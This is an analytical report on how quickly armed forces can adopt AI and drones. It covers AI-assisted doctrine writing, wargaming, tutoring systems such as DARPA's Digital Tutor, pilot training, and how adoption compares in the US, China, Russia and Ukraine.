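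The U.S. Army deliberately chose to gain experience with small drones before writing doctrine for them. Creed explained in the Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026) that most of the past year's work went into getting drones to units and learning to use them, and that the doctrine would follow from their experience. AI can't write up the lessons from that experience until units have learned them.

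### What AI has done for the doctrine writers

*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reported in February that Creed's staff at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas had trained all their writers in basic AI use and wanted one expert in each division, though the changes so far had been small. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a job that could take a new writer days. Another turned a writer's rough thoughts into three paragraphs, of which the staff kept one sentence.

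The tools also make mistakes. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the writers, said in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* that the most common one is an invented source, such as a 1994 article by a Colonel Jones. Creed requires people to check every line AI produces, so the time saved on drafting depends on how fast they can read.

Army intelligence doctrine writers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona have reported a much bigger time saving. One of them, Adam Wells, said in KGUN 9's *How AI is helping US Army doctrine writers create training manuals faster* that a manual used to take two to two and a half years. His team was about to publish a new Field Manual 2-0, on intelligence, after 11 months, which would save 13 to 19 months, or more than half the time.

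AI probably doesn't account for all of the speedup. The writers had been using it for only about six months, so they must have worked on the manual for several months without it. The Army was also trying to update its doctrine faster in general. And the evidence is one writer's account of one manual.

Even saving 19 months would shorten the adoption lag only if units were waiting for the manual, as they sometimes are. The units that received Replicator's drones had no guidance on using them, and a decent provisional guide within weeks would have helped. But units don't always follow the manuals they have. The 2017 edition of Field Manual 3-0 shifted the Army's focus to large wars against powerful states, yet nine years later Hooker (2026) argued in *The State of the US Army* that the Army was still dangerously optimised for counterinsurgency. That is a critic's judgement, but if it is even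 partly right, the longer delay came after the manual was published.

AI may be more useful for noticing what has changed on the battlefield. McMahan can give it 10 to 30 reports from exercises or from Ukraine and ask what they have in common. According to an article in War on the Rocks, delays in official doctrine slowed the spread of ways to counter roadside bombs during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. With AI, analysts might spot a new kind of bomb in a week's reports and warn every unit the next day. Spreading tactics faster would matter a great deal to the troops at risk, but it would do less to persuade an army to reorganise its infantry around drones.

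### Three changes that took decades

Historians have studied in detail three large changes in how armed forces fight. One was AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine for beating a larger Soviet force by attacking both along its front line and deep behind it.

| Change | Starting point | Doctrine and practice | Use in a major war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German armoured warfare | First tank attack, 1916 | New manual from 1921, first panzer divisions in 1935 | France, 1940 | 24 years |
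| US carrier warfare | First flat-decked carrier, 1918 | Mock strike on the Panama Canal, 1929 | Midway, 1942 | 24 years |
| AirLand Battle | Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | Manuals in 1976 and 1982 | Gulf War, 1991 | 18 years |

The totals overstate how long the changes needed, because the end dates depend on when a war came. They also include some time spent on invention, since the tanks of 1916 moved at walking pace. But writing the doctrine was clearly not the main delay. The US Army rewrote its main manual twice in the nine years after 1973, replacing the 1976 version because it was widely criticised as too defensive. It also opened a desert training centre in California, where visiting brigades fought a resident force that used Soviet tactics, and often lost.

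Scholars disagree about what causes the delay. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argued that armed forces seldom change their doctrine on their own, because change brings uncertainty and upsets the hierarchy. Civilian leaders have to push them, and usually do so when alarmed by a foreign threat. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), thought civilians had less influence, because officers decide who gets promoted. In his account, peacetime change happens when respected senior officers create a career path for young officers who practise the new way of fighting, and takes about as long as those officers need to reach high rank.

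The US Navy fits Rosen's account well. Rear Admiral William Moffett built up naval aviation as a career in the 1920s, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for aviators. The Navy also saved time by teaching senior officers to fly. Ernest King, who led the Navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot at 48.

Rivalry between branches can slow change, as it did in the US Army. A 1920 law gave all the Army's tanks to the infantry, so the cavalry had to call its own tanks "combat cars". O'Brien (2016), in *The Doctrine of Military Change*, recalls that the Army entered the Second World War with horse cavalry facing Japanese tanks in the Philippines, and ended it as a competent mechanised force. The change took less than four years of war, after two decades of peace had failed to bring it about.

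Williamson Murray and Allan Millett's collection *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) puts more weight on honest study and realistic exercises. After 1918 Germany assigned hundreds of officers to study the lessons of the war. The peace treaty banned it from having tanks, so its troops practised with dummies. Britain, which had invented the tank, tried out a mechanised force in 1927 but soon disbanded it. It didn't hold a formal inquiry into the war's lessons until 1932.

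AI could help most with the causes that Murray and Millett emphasise, because it can study a war's records quickly and help design better exercises. It can do much less about promotions or jealousy between branches. If Rosen is right, peacetime change would stay slow even with very capable AI, unless the people in charge of promotions changed their minds.

### Helicopters with drones attached

The US Army's pairing of Apache helicopters with Shadow drones from 2014 to 2025 shows how a force can fit new equipment to an old idea. The task force that first paired Apaches with drones, in Iraq in 2006, had assigned each aircraft according to the mission and kept changing its methods. The 2014 programme began as a stopgap because the Army was retiring its scout helicopters. Steckler explains that the Army chose the Shadow because it was familiar and an Apache pilot could take control of it. The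 drone's job was to find and mark targets while the helicopter fired from behind cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way spoke of giving drone operators a "gun pilot mentality", but nobody seems to have considered whether the pilots should change how they thought.

One company commander said the unit left its Shadows behind because the Army had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft in the country. But the Army tended to promote officers who persisted and reported success, and junior leaders had few ways to pass on bad news. The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the pairing and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end.

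Using AI to write manuals in a day would only have meant teaching the helicopter-centred idea sooner. AI might have helped more by reading flight logs and showing senior leaders how often Shadows stayed on the ground. The leaders would then not have had to rely on reports from officers who wanted a promotion, though they would still have had to act on the information.

### A command for autonomous weapons

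The Pentagon is now trying to change its organisation faster. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would sit under an existing command (Inside Government Contracts, *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a higher-level combatant command led by a four-star general (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026).

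On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. It would combine the buying and use of drones, and move money and decisions closer to front-line units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service would also set up its own part of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

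A memo of 30 November set the deadlines, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, made public:

- 4 December 2026: direct the services on career fields for robotics
- 31 December: confer with Congress on the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability

One year from announcement to a working headquarters would be fast, but it has a precedent. US Cyber Command reached the same milestone in 2010, 11 months after the order to create it. But the force a headquarters commands can take much longer to get ready. Cyber Command's 133 teams weren't all fully operational until 2018.

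AI can't do much about the obstacles to these deadlines. Creating a new combatant command requires a law, though the memo notes that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in late October.

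Under the plan, a civilian is forcing the change, which is Posen's remedy, and ordering new career paths, which is Rosen's. A lieutenant who entered the robotics field in 2027 would normally become a colonel in the late 2040s. Retraining officers who are already senior, as the Navy did with King, could save most of those two decades.

More capable AI might also require a larger reorganisation. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for smaller, AI-enabled staffs in place of a headquarters model that is about 200 years old. Many of the officers who would have to agree hold posts that the change would abolish, which is the kind of organisational obstacle Horowitz's theory describes.

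### Could AI wargames replace exercises?

People who expect faster change can reasonably reply that armed forces needed decades in the past partly because they could hold only a few large exercises a year. On this view, AI could play both sides of a simulated war millions of times, try thousands of ways to organise a brigade, and find the best one in a week.

AI already makes it quicker to set up a simulation. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a Breaking Defense report that AI agents can build a scenario in hours, when specialists used to need weeks. According to the report, planning teams that used AI analysed a mission 36% faster than control groups and did work at least as good. The report promotes an e-book from Scale AI, which the Pentagon has hired to provide this kind of software, so the figures deserve some caution. They also measure planning rather than inventing better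 doctrine.

Wargames have produced new doctrine before. In games at the US Naval War College in the early 1920s, players found that the force of an air attack depended on how many aircraft arrived at once. Joseph Reeves, who had worked at the college, took charge of the fleet's carrier aircraft in 1925 and tried the idea on the Navy's first carrier, the *Langley*. The idea came from games played years earlier, but the crew still had to work out at sea how to land, park and relaunch aircraft quickly, which raised the number they operated from about a dozen to about 40.

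Playing more games reduces only one kind of error. If two tactics are equally good, each should win half the time, and the standard error of the measured win rate after n games is:

√(0.25/n)

The standard error of a simulated win rate near 50% is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 0.05 after a million. But if the simulation assumes that drones find 70% of hidden tanks when they would really find 30%, a million games would favour the wrong tactic, and the small standard error would make the result look reliable. Only trials with real drones, real tanks and crews who are trying to hide can correct the 70% figure.

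Leaders can also reject a result they don't like. In the Pentagon's Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sank 16 American ships in simulation. The organisers refloated them and restricted what he could do next. They did this partly because troops were waiting to take part in the rest of the exercise, but it weakened the lesson of his attack.

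AI wargaming therefore looks more useful for choosing which exercises to run than for replacing them. An army that tested one new brigade design each summer would need six years to test six. If AI wargames correctly ruled out four of them, the army could test the other two in two years. The saving would grow as exercise results made the simulation more accurate. The army would still have to train soldiers in the chosen design and convince its generals that it works.

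### Following one change through the army

The Army could find out which parts of changing doctrine take the most time by following a single change, such as a new way for infantry companies to use drones. It could give six randomly chosen brigades an AI-drafted guide within a month and update it every week, while another six waited for the normal manual. After 6, 12 and 18 months, each brigade would fight the same opponent at a training centre, and judges who didn't know which brigades had the guide would assess them.

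If the brigades with the guide fought better from the start, the slow writing of doctrine had been holding the others back. If the two groups fought equally well until the brigades without the guide had held more exercises, practice would be the bottleneck. The Army could test the wargames at the same time by having AI rank the brigade designs before each exercise and comparing the ranking with the results.

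Changes in officers' careers would take longer to judge. Each year, the Pentagon could publish how many officers from the new robotics fields it selects for command, compared with pilots and tank officers of the same age. It could also publish how many drones each unit takes on deployment and how many it leaves at home, which would have revealed the trouble with the Shadow drone years before the Army gave up on it.

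## Can AI tutors and simulators shorten military training?

A new way of fighting needs people who can fly drones, repair networks and lead the units. An army can approve new doctrine and still lack those people for years, because soldiers need time to learn and often have to wait for a course, an aircraft or a promotion.

### From recruit to leader

A recruit goes through basic training, then a school for a particular job, then further training in a unit. According to Steckler, US Army soldiers who operate larger drones train for a year or more before they can fly real missions. Becoming an aircraft commander, the person in charge of a single drone, takes much longer. Leading a unit takes years of varied jobs, and promotion rules usually set a minimum time at each rank.

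AI tutors can shorten learning time but not the minimum time in rank, and they can do little about a shortage of aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Undergraduate Pilot Training Program Targets 1,500 Pilots Annually* (2025) describes several causes of delay in US Air Force pilot training. Most new officers graduate in the spring, but pilot classes start throughout the year, so some officers wait months for a place. In fiscal 2024, the training aircraft were fit to fly missions less than 65% of the time. The Air Force also struggled to hire simulator instructors, a shortage that AI might ease.

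Soldiers can wait longer for a course to start than they spend taking it. The US Army's new course on small drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. If start dates are evenly spaced, a soldier who becomes free at a random time waits just over four weeks on average. Running the course twice as often would save about two weeks, more than the week and a half saved by teaching it in half the time.

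### The Digital Tutor

The most striking evidence for faster learning comes from the Digital Tutor, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed to train the Navy's computer technicians. DARPA's team auditioned computing experts and chose 24 who were also good at one-on-one teaching. The team recorded them teaching a 16-week course and built software that imitated their methods. The software gave students faults to fix on real Navy systems, tracked what they did and prompted them to explain their reasoning, but rarely gave them the answer. Navy instructors stayed in the classroom to help.

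Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, evaluated the tutor for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The final evaluation, in spring 2012, compared three groups of 12 people. One had finished the 16-week tutor course and another a 35-week classroom course. The third had an average of 9.6 years of fleet experience, and their commands considered them especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days fixing faults. The evaluation also included written tests, interviews and other exercises.

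The table gives the tutor group's advantage as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

| Test | Against experienced technicians | Against classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults | 4.19 | 7.98 |
| Written knowledge | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Interview | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Network design | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.52 |
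| Security | −0.97 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The results for fixing faults are impressive but easy to misread. *DARPA Digital Tutor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the underlying scores. The tutor's teams solved 74% of the problems they attempted, the experienced teams 52% and the classroom teams 38%. The tutor group's lead over the experienced technicians is about 0.9 standard deviations when measured against the spread of scores on individual problems. The official figure of 4.19 standard deviations is probably so high because it compares total scores, which vary less. The tutor group did worst on security, where DARPA had lost its expert tutor and relied largely on lectures.

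An earlier trial is better evidence that the tutor speeds up training because it tested more people and scored them individually. After seven weeks with the tutor, 20 students averaged 26.6 points for fixing faults, while 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7.

We should be cautious about claims that the tutor gave students years of experience in months, because the experienced technicians did significantly better than the classroom graduates only on security, despite having almost a decade more practice. *An Analysis of Personalized Learning Systems for Navy Training and Education Settings* (Robbins, 2016) suggests that the tests favoured people fresh from school, because technicians at sea often specialise and forget the rest.

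Robbins also reports a Navy survey of how graduates did at work, which was much less favorable to the tutor. It covered 58 tutor graduates, 59 graduates of the traditional course, and their supervisors. Supervisors rated the tutor graduates worse on four of 33 important tasks and about the same on the other 29. The supervisors knew who had taken which course, which may have biased their ratings. The tutor course also cost more, at $88,000 per student against $56,000.

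Employers outside the Navy seemed more impressed. Of 100 veterans who began a civilian version, 97 finished, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (2017). The 86 who looked for work started on an average of $73,000, which is typical pay for someone with three to five years' experience, though the study had no comparison group.

### How much time the Navy saved

The Navy's version of the tutor course took 27 weeks instead of 37, according to the Navy News Service. If its graduates were about as good as the others, the Navy cut training time by 27%, which is useful but much less than one might expect from the test scores. Students used the tutor for only 18 of the 27 weeks and spent the rest on Navy systems and other basics.

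DARPA had also fixed the original tutor course at 16 weeks, so students who learned quickly got harder problems instead of leaving early. Fletcher and Morrison cite research showing that letting students skip what they already know can cut learning time by up to a third, but they add that schools struggle when students finish at different times. A sailor who finishes in week 12 doesn't reach the fleet any sooner if the Navy assigns everyone to ships in week 16.

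The tutor itself took years to adopt. Work on it began in 2007 and the software did well in the 2012 evaluation, but the Navy's first class didn't start until March 2015.

The U.S. Navy later got technicians to their ships sooner by postponing some of their training rather than by teaching better. It says it began teaching them what they would need in their first 18 to 24 months at work, then bringing them back to school for more.

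### Tutors built on language models

The Digital Tutor predates language models, and its results were unusually good for its time. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reviewed 50 evaluations of tutoring software and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to the 75th percentile.

More recent studies suggest that language models can teach well if developers design them to. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) studied 194 Harvard physics students who took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes instead of an hour. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did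 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

Neither study followed people into a job or a war. For its basic electricity course, the Navy is adopting an adaptive tutor that identifies each student's weaknesses and alerts the instructor. According to Navy STP's *SoarTech Success Story* (2025), the tutor's developer won a first contract in 2015 and one for the prototype in 2021, so this project has not moved quickly either.

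AI may save more time in writing courses than in teaching them. Robbins cites estimates of up to 200 hours of work for each hour of tutoring software. The Digital Tutor taught for about six hours a day over 16 weeks, or about 480 hours. At that rate, a similar course could take up to 96,000 hours to build, roughly a year's work for 50 people. Other developers can't easily copy the original, because, as Matuschak complains in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, the published descriptions give too little detail to build on. If advanced AI could write such a course in a week, the course could be ready when a new weapon arrived.

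But the Digital Tutor worked by copying experts, and a new weapon doesn't have any yet. Its designers know how it should behave, but the first crews have to learn how it actually behaves in mud, under jamming and after a long night. AI could then turn their experience into lessons for everyone else. AI would therefore probably save more time for later units than for the first to get the weapon. That still matters because the adoption lag lasts until use is widespread.

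### Pilots and simulators

In 2018 the US Air Force began Pilot Training Next, an experiment in training pilots with virtual-reality headsets and AI. Task & Purpose's *The Air Force Used VR To Train Pilots In Half The Time* reports that the first class took four months instead of about a year. Thirteen of its 15 officers earned their wings, according to AVweb's *Air Force Tries VR Training*. Heather Wilson, then secretary of the Air Force, said new students normally flew about ten minutes of a 90-minute training flight themselves. The Air Education and Training Command reported that students with virtual practice flew about 90% of their first flights themselves.

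The Air Force then put a modified version into its regular schools. It dropped some features of the experiment, including the simulators in students' apartments, according to AviationPros' *The Air Force Is Producing New Pilots Much Faster*. Students now earned their wings in seven months instead of a year, but they then spent about five more months learning to fly fighters, bombers or transport aircraft, as Air Force Times' *Air Force praises new pilot training but struggles to hire instructors* (2022) explains. Training therefore still took about a year in total.

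In 2025 the Air Force began replacing this course with one that includes more flying, and it planned to train all its pilots that way by 2027. Students on the new course spend up to 139 days at a civilian flying school, then 108 training days at an Air Force base. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they fly nearly 200 hours, up from about 127. The figures in Air Education and Training Command's *Boosting Readiness* add up to about 175 hours, which would still be a 38% increase.

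The Air Force made this change because its old training aircraft could not fly enough hours and their replacement, the T-7, was years late, not because simulators had failed. Officials expected the new course to be faster overall, even with more flying. Students would reach the Air Force base already knowing how to navigate and fly on instruments, so the military part could be shorter. The Air Force also kept 50 hours of simulator time. By September 2026, it was on track to graduate 1,500 pilots in the fiscal year, a target it had missed for years, though it still had a shortage of 2,407 pilots, according to *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year* (Stassis, 2026).

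New pilots also need experience, and a shortage of flying can delay that for years. An expert at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, said that fighter pilots were flying about one sortie a month but needed around nine to be ready for combat (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum to be deemed combat ready*). If a pilot needed 90 sorties before leading others in the air, that would take ten months at nine a month, but seven and a half years at one a month. Simulators could replace some of those sorties, but pilots also have to practise in real aircraft, where they face actual weather and fear.

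Even experienced pilots take a long time to learn a new aircraft, as some of Ukraine's best did with the F-16. But arranging the supply of jets took up part of the 15 months before the first ones arrived, so better teaching could have removed only some of the delay.

### Drones that need less skill

Training for small drones is much shorter. Besides the Army's three-week course, the US Marine Corps has six courses lasting two to fifteen days. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that pilots who fly using a drone's camera view need about three months to become even minimally effective in battle. This doesn't show that Americans learn faster, because the American figures cover only classroom time, while the Ukrainian figure is how long pilots take to become useful. An American who finishes the three-week course may well need another two months of practice.

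AI might shorten training more by making some of these skills unnecessary. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 a drone. Once the pilot has chosen a target, a drone with this kind of guidance can keep flying towards it even if jamming cuts the link, so the pilot doesn't have to steer through the hardest part of the flight. One analyst told Steckler that at least 80% of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, so automation has a lot to replace. But Ukraine still trains tens of thousands of drone pilots. Steckler expects better autonomy to require less of operators, though they would still need some training to be able and willing to use it.

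Operators also need training to supervise a machine. Kreps (2025) warns in *AI on the Frontline* that when armed forces deploy AI faster, they shorten training and operators rehearse fewer situations. Kreps's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. The crew misread ambiguous signals under stress, which Kreps links to poor preparation for degraded conditions.

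The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its supervisor gets at catching its mistakes. If a drone made a dangerous error once in 500 missions and an operator supervised 100 missions a year, the operator would see one error every five years. A simulator could show the operator twenty in an afternoon. Fletcher and Morrison describe an Air Force training program called Sherlock that gave technicians similar practice. After 20 to 25 hours with it, they had improved at diagnosing difficult, rare faults about as much as they would have in four years on the job. But a simulator, like a test, can only include errors that someone has thought of.

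For cheap drones that attack a target a person has chosen, autonomy will probably remove more training than it adds. This is less likely for a system that defends a ship or picks its own targets, because its supervisor has to know when to overrule it and may have only seconds to do so.

### Following recruits into their units

An army could test AI tutors when it adopts its next weapon. It would randomly assign recruits to an AI tutor or the usual instructors, and give half of each group extra time on the range. All recruits would take the same practical test and join a unit as soon as they passed. Six months later, examiners who didn't know how each soldier had trained would assess them in a field exercise. This design would avoid the main weakness of the Navy's survey.

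The army would also record how many days each recruit spent learning and how many they spent waiting. If the tutor group reached their units sooner and did as well in the exercise, AI would be shortening the lag. If only the extra range time made a difference, the army would do better to buy more ranges.

A separate trial could test whether autonomy reduces the skill operators need. One group would learn to fly a drone by hand before supervising its autonomous version, and another would learn only to supervise. After a few months of routine flights, the organisers would jam the link, feed the drone false targets and see which operators noticed. If the second group did just as well, armed forces could safely drop the manual flying lessons.

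## Would authoritarian states field AI faster?

Most of the delays described so far are American, such as Congress refusing to retire an old drone, lawyers having to review a weapon, or a company rejecting the Pentagon's terms. An authoritarian government could overrule its legislature, lawyers and companies, so it might field AI sooner than a democracy with better models. But it might then lose the time it saved, because rulers who fear their own officers tend to run their armies in ways that make new equipment hard to use well.

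### What a ruler can skip

In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in AI breakthroughs while their government adopts them slowly, and that China may "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". This fits Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. China's leaders can move money without the kind of persuasion that Congress requires. Horowitz, who helped drive Replicator, recalls that moving 0.05% of the defence budget to it took more than 40 briefings to Congress.

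Authoritarian states also have more power over companies. Meta bought the AI firm Manus for $2 billion in December 2025, and four months later Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the deal, according to War on the Rocks. A government with that power could probably keep a company from refusing military work the way Anthropic did. But *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that the more a state controls private experts, the less it benefits from their expertise. The paper's evidence comes from the United States, so it is only suggestive about China.

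Fewer legal constraints probably save an authoritarian state little time, because legal and senior review are a small part of a long weapon programme. An authoritarian government might save more by tolerating losses. If it controls the press, it can send an unreliable drone to the front and let soldiers discover the faults, with little risk of a public inquiry.

However, a government that tolerates casualties also has less reason to replace soldiers with machines. After an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS. A country that will send so many aircraft to rescue two people has a strong motive to buy aircraft without crews.

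### Armies built to prevent coups

*Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) explains why some governments deliberately weaken their own armies. Rulers who fear a coup guard against it first, even when a foreign enemy is also dangerous, because they often have time to recover from misjudging a distant war but usually not from misjudging a coup. They limit the skills that win battles because those skills would also help officers seize the capital.

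Talmadge compares four areas of military life. The last column of the table applies the argument to drones.

| Area | Army built to win wars | Army built to prevent coups | Likely effect on drone units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit | By loyalty, with successful officers under suspicion | The best drone commander loses the job |
| Training | Frequent and realistic | Restricted, especially near the capital | Crews rarely practise with live weapons |
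| Command | Officers in the field can decide | Headquarters decides almost everything | The target moves while crews wait for permission |
| Information | Units share it freely | Officers avoid reporting bad news | Faults stay hidden |

Hidden faults could cancel the time central direction saves. In the 120-month example, a ruler who cut the requirements and funding stage from 24 months to six would deliver the weapon after 102 months. If officers had concealed faults that took two years to fix, units would not be using it effectively until month 126.

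Under this theory, authoritarian states can also have armies close to the war-winning model. Talmadge puts communist North Vietnam in that group, alongside Israel and the United States. The risk of a coup depends on how strong a country's political institutions are and on whether its soldiers and rulers have clashed before. Single-party states tend to be fairly safe from coups, which may help explain China's successes in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962. Personal and military dictatorships are much more exposed. Saddam Hussein's Iraq mostly followed the coup-prevention model, as did the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. Stalin began to loosen his grip on the army once Nazi Germany became the greater threat to his rule.

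By this reasoning, China should be able to adopt AI well unless its leader, Xi Jinping, has come to fear his generals.

### What China has asked for

The best public evidence that China moves quickly comes from its procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Many gave suppliers only three to six months to finish the work. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

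Those months aren't comparable with the eleven years that a major American weapon takes, because most of the requests had small budgets, many were probably for prototypes, and Probasco and colleagues identified none for a major weapon. They could not tell which projects worked or reached units, and they had no access to classified requests. A deadline is also only a target, as the Pentagon's flagship AI projects showed. There is no comparable public record for Chinese suppliers.

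The PLA's buying is bureaucratic too. Many of its procurement requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, though it has made exceptions, such as for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 1,560 organisations won AI contracts in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led.

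According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese experts worry about how the PLA collects and manages data, about its advanced sensors, and about weak standards and testing. They also doubt that it can build trustworthy AI and keep its networks secure, problems the US military shares. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) adds that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as the electronic signatures of radars and weapons.

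These complaints are evidence of real obstacles, but they are also mildly encouraging for the PLA, because experts would be unlikely to publish lists of problems in an army where nobody dared to report one. However, it is safer to criticise a sensor than a general, so the complaints don't show that people can freely report their commanders' mistakes.

### The purge of the generals

*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 senior officers officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. The second figure is less certain because it relies on officers' absence from meetings they should have attended. Together, the cases affect about 52% of the PLA's leadership positions. Corruption was one of the causes, particularly in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Investigators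 have examined the force's procurement as far back as 2015.

The highest-ranking officer purged was Zhang Youxia, Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A party meeting in October 2026 confirmed the expulsion of Zhang and 15 other military figures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). Zhang was the most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in China's last war, against Vietnam in 1979. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported in September that five of the commission's seven seats were empty.

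Everyday operations have continued, and overall Chinese military activity in the region increased in 2025. Complicated exercises seem to have suffered more. In 2024 the PLA began two large exercises around Taiwan within four days of the events that provoked them. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin one in April and 12 to begin another in December. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and the number involving several services working together fell from four to none. Lin and colleagues think the purges were the likely cause, though political timing could also explain the delays. If they are right, AI adoption will probably suffer too, because different services learn to use new systems together in large exercises.

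Experts disagree about how Xi's purges will affect the PLA in the longer term. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Taylor Fravel notes that officers typically spend three to five years at one grade before they can be promoted, so Xi can't refill the top posts quickly. Thomas Christensen expects the new generals to have a strong incentive to send Xi only good news. Joel Wuthnow thinks the replacements will be better educated and more comfortable with technology, which could leave the PLA stronger. A China Leadership Monitor analysis of dismissed officers' careers concludes that Xi mainly wanted to make the PLA readier for war.

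Talmadge's theory is compatible with authoritarian states fielding AI faster or slower, depending on whether their armies are built to win wars or to prevent coups. The first kind of army dismisses generals who perform badly and the second dismisses generals who become too popular, but outsiders may be unable to tell the two kinds of purge apart for years.

### Delta, Svod and the V2U

Russia's adoption of AI is easier to observe because its army is fighting. Russia started well behind Ukraine in software. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It grew one application at a time and now combines reports from drones, satellites and listening devices, helps units track one another's drones, and uses AI to analyse live video. Russian military theorists have named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow is now urgently building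 an equivalent called Svod, according to CSIS.

Russia has in effect shelved a command system, about twenty years old, that was designed from the top down. Its drone units now use Glaz/Groza, software that civilians developed to meet demand from the front. Central direction therefore gave Russia no advantage in this case. Democracies can fail in the same way. CSIS criticises the Pentagon for starting with grand plans to connect all its forces and then taking years to deliver anything to users.

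Russia may be ahead in putting autonomy on the drone itself. CSIS judges that Russia's V2U drone has come closest to full autonomy, which would mean planning a route, navigating without GPS, finding a target and choosing how to strike it. But CSIS is inconsistent about how close, stating first that nobody has fielded such autonomy and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It also doesn't estimate how many V2Us Russia has used or how often they hit the right target, so the V2U is decent evidence of early use in combat, but not of effective use at scale.

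### Regime type or war?

A fair comparison has to separate the type of government from the pressure it is under.

| | Fighting a long major war | Under less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Ukraine: Delta, and drone approvals in as little as two weeks | United States: an average of eleven years for a major weapon, about four for Maven |
| Authoritarian state | Russia: the V2U and Glaz/Groza, but a late start on Svod | China: fast prototypes, with little known about adoption |

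Ukraine adopts drones much faster than the United States, though both are democracies. War explains this difference much better than regime type does. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that Ukraine can ignore rules, such as those on building an explosives plant near a town, because it is at war.

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, neither side is clearly faster at everything. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Ukraine has had more to lose and has received a lot of foreign help. Horowitz is worried about the comparison between the United States and China, where the evidence is weakest. Some of China's advantages, such as its drone factories, have little to do with regime type and would also benefit a democracy that had them.

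On this evidence, wartime pressure matters more to the speed of adoption than whether a country is democratic. An authoritarian state with strong institutions may still have an edge in peacetime, when a democracy has little reason to hurry, but nobody has yet shown that China has adopted AI faster as a result.

### Would a ruler trust the machine?

Advanced AI could help a ruler who doubts their officers' skill. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants AI to support decisions partly because it doesn't trust its officers to make good ones. An army with weak staff officers may gain more from a capable AI planner than one with experienced staff, and so have more reason to adopt it. But Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, warns that centralised decision-making may make such tools less useful to the PLA. A unit gains little from getting advice in seconds if it then has to wait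 an hour for headquarters to approve it.

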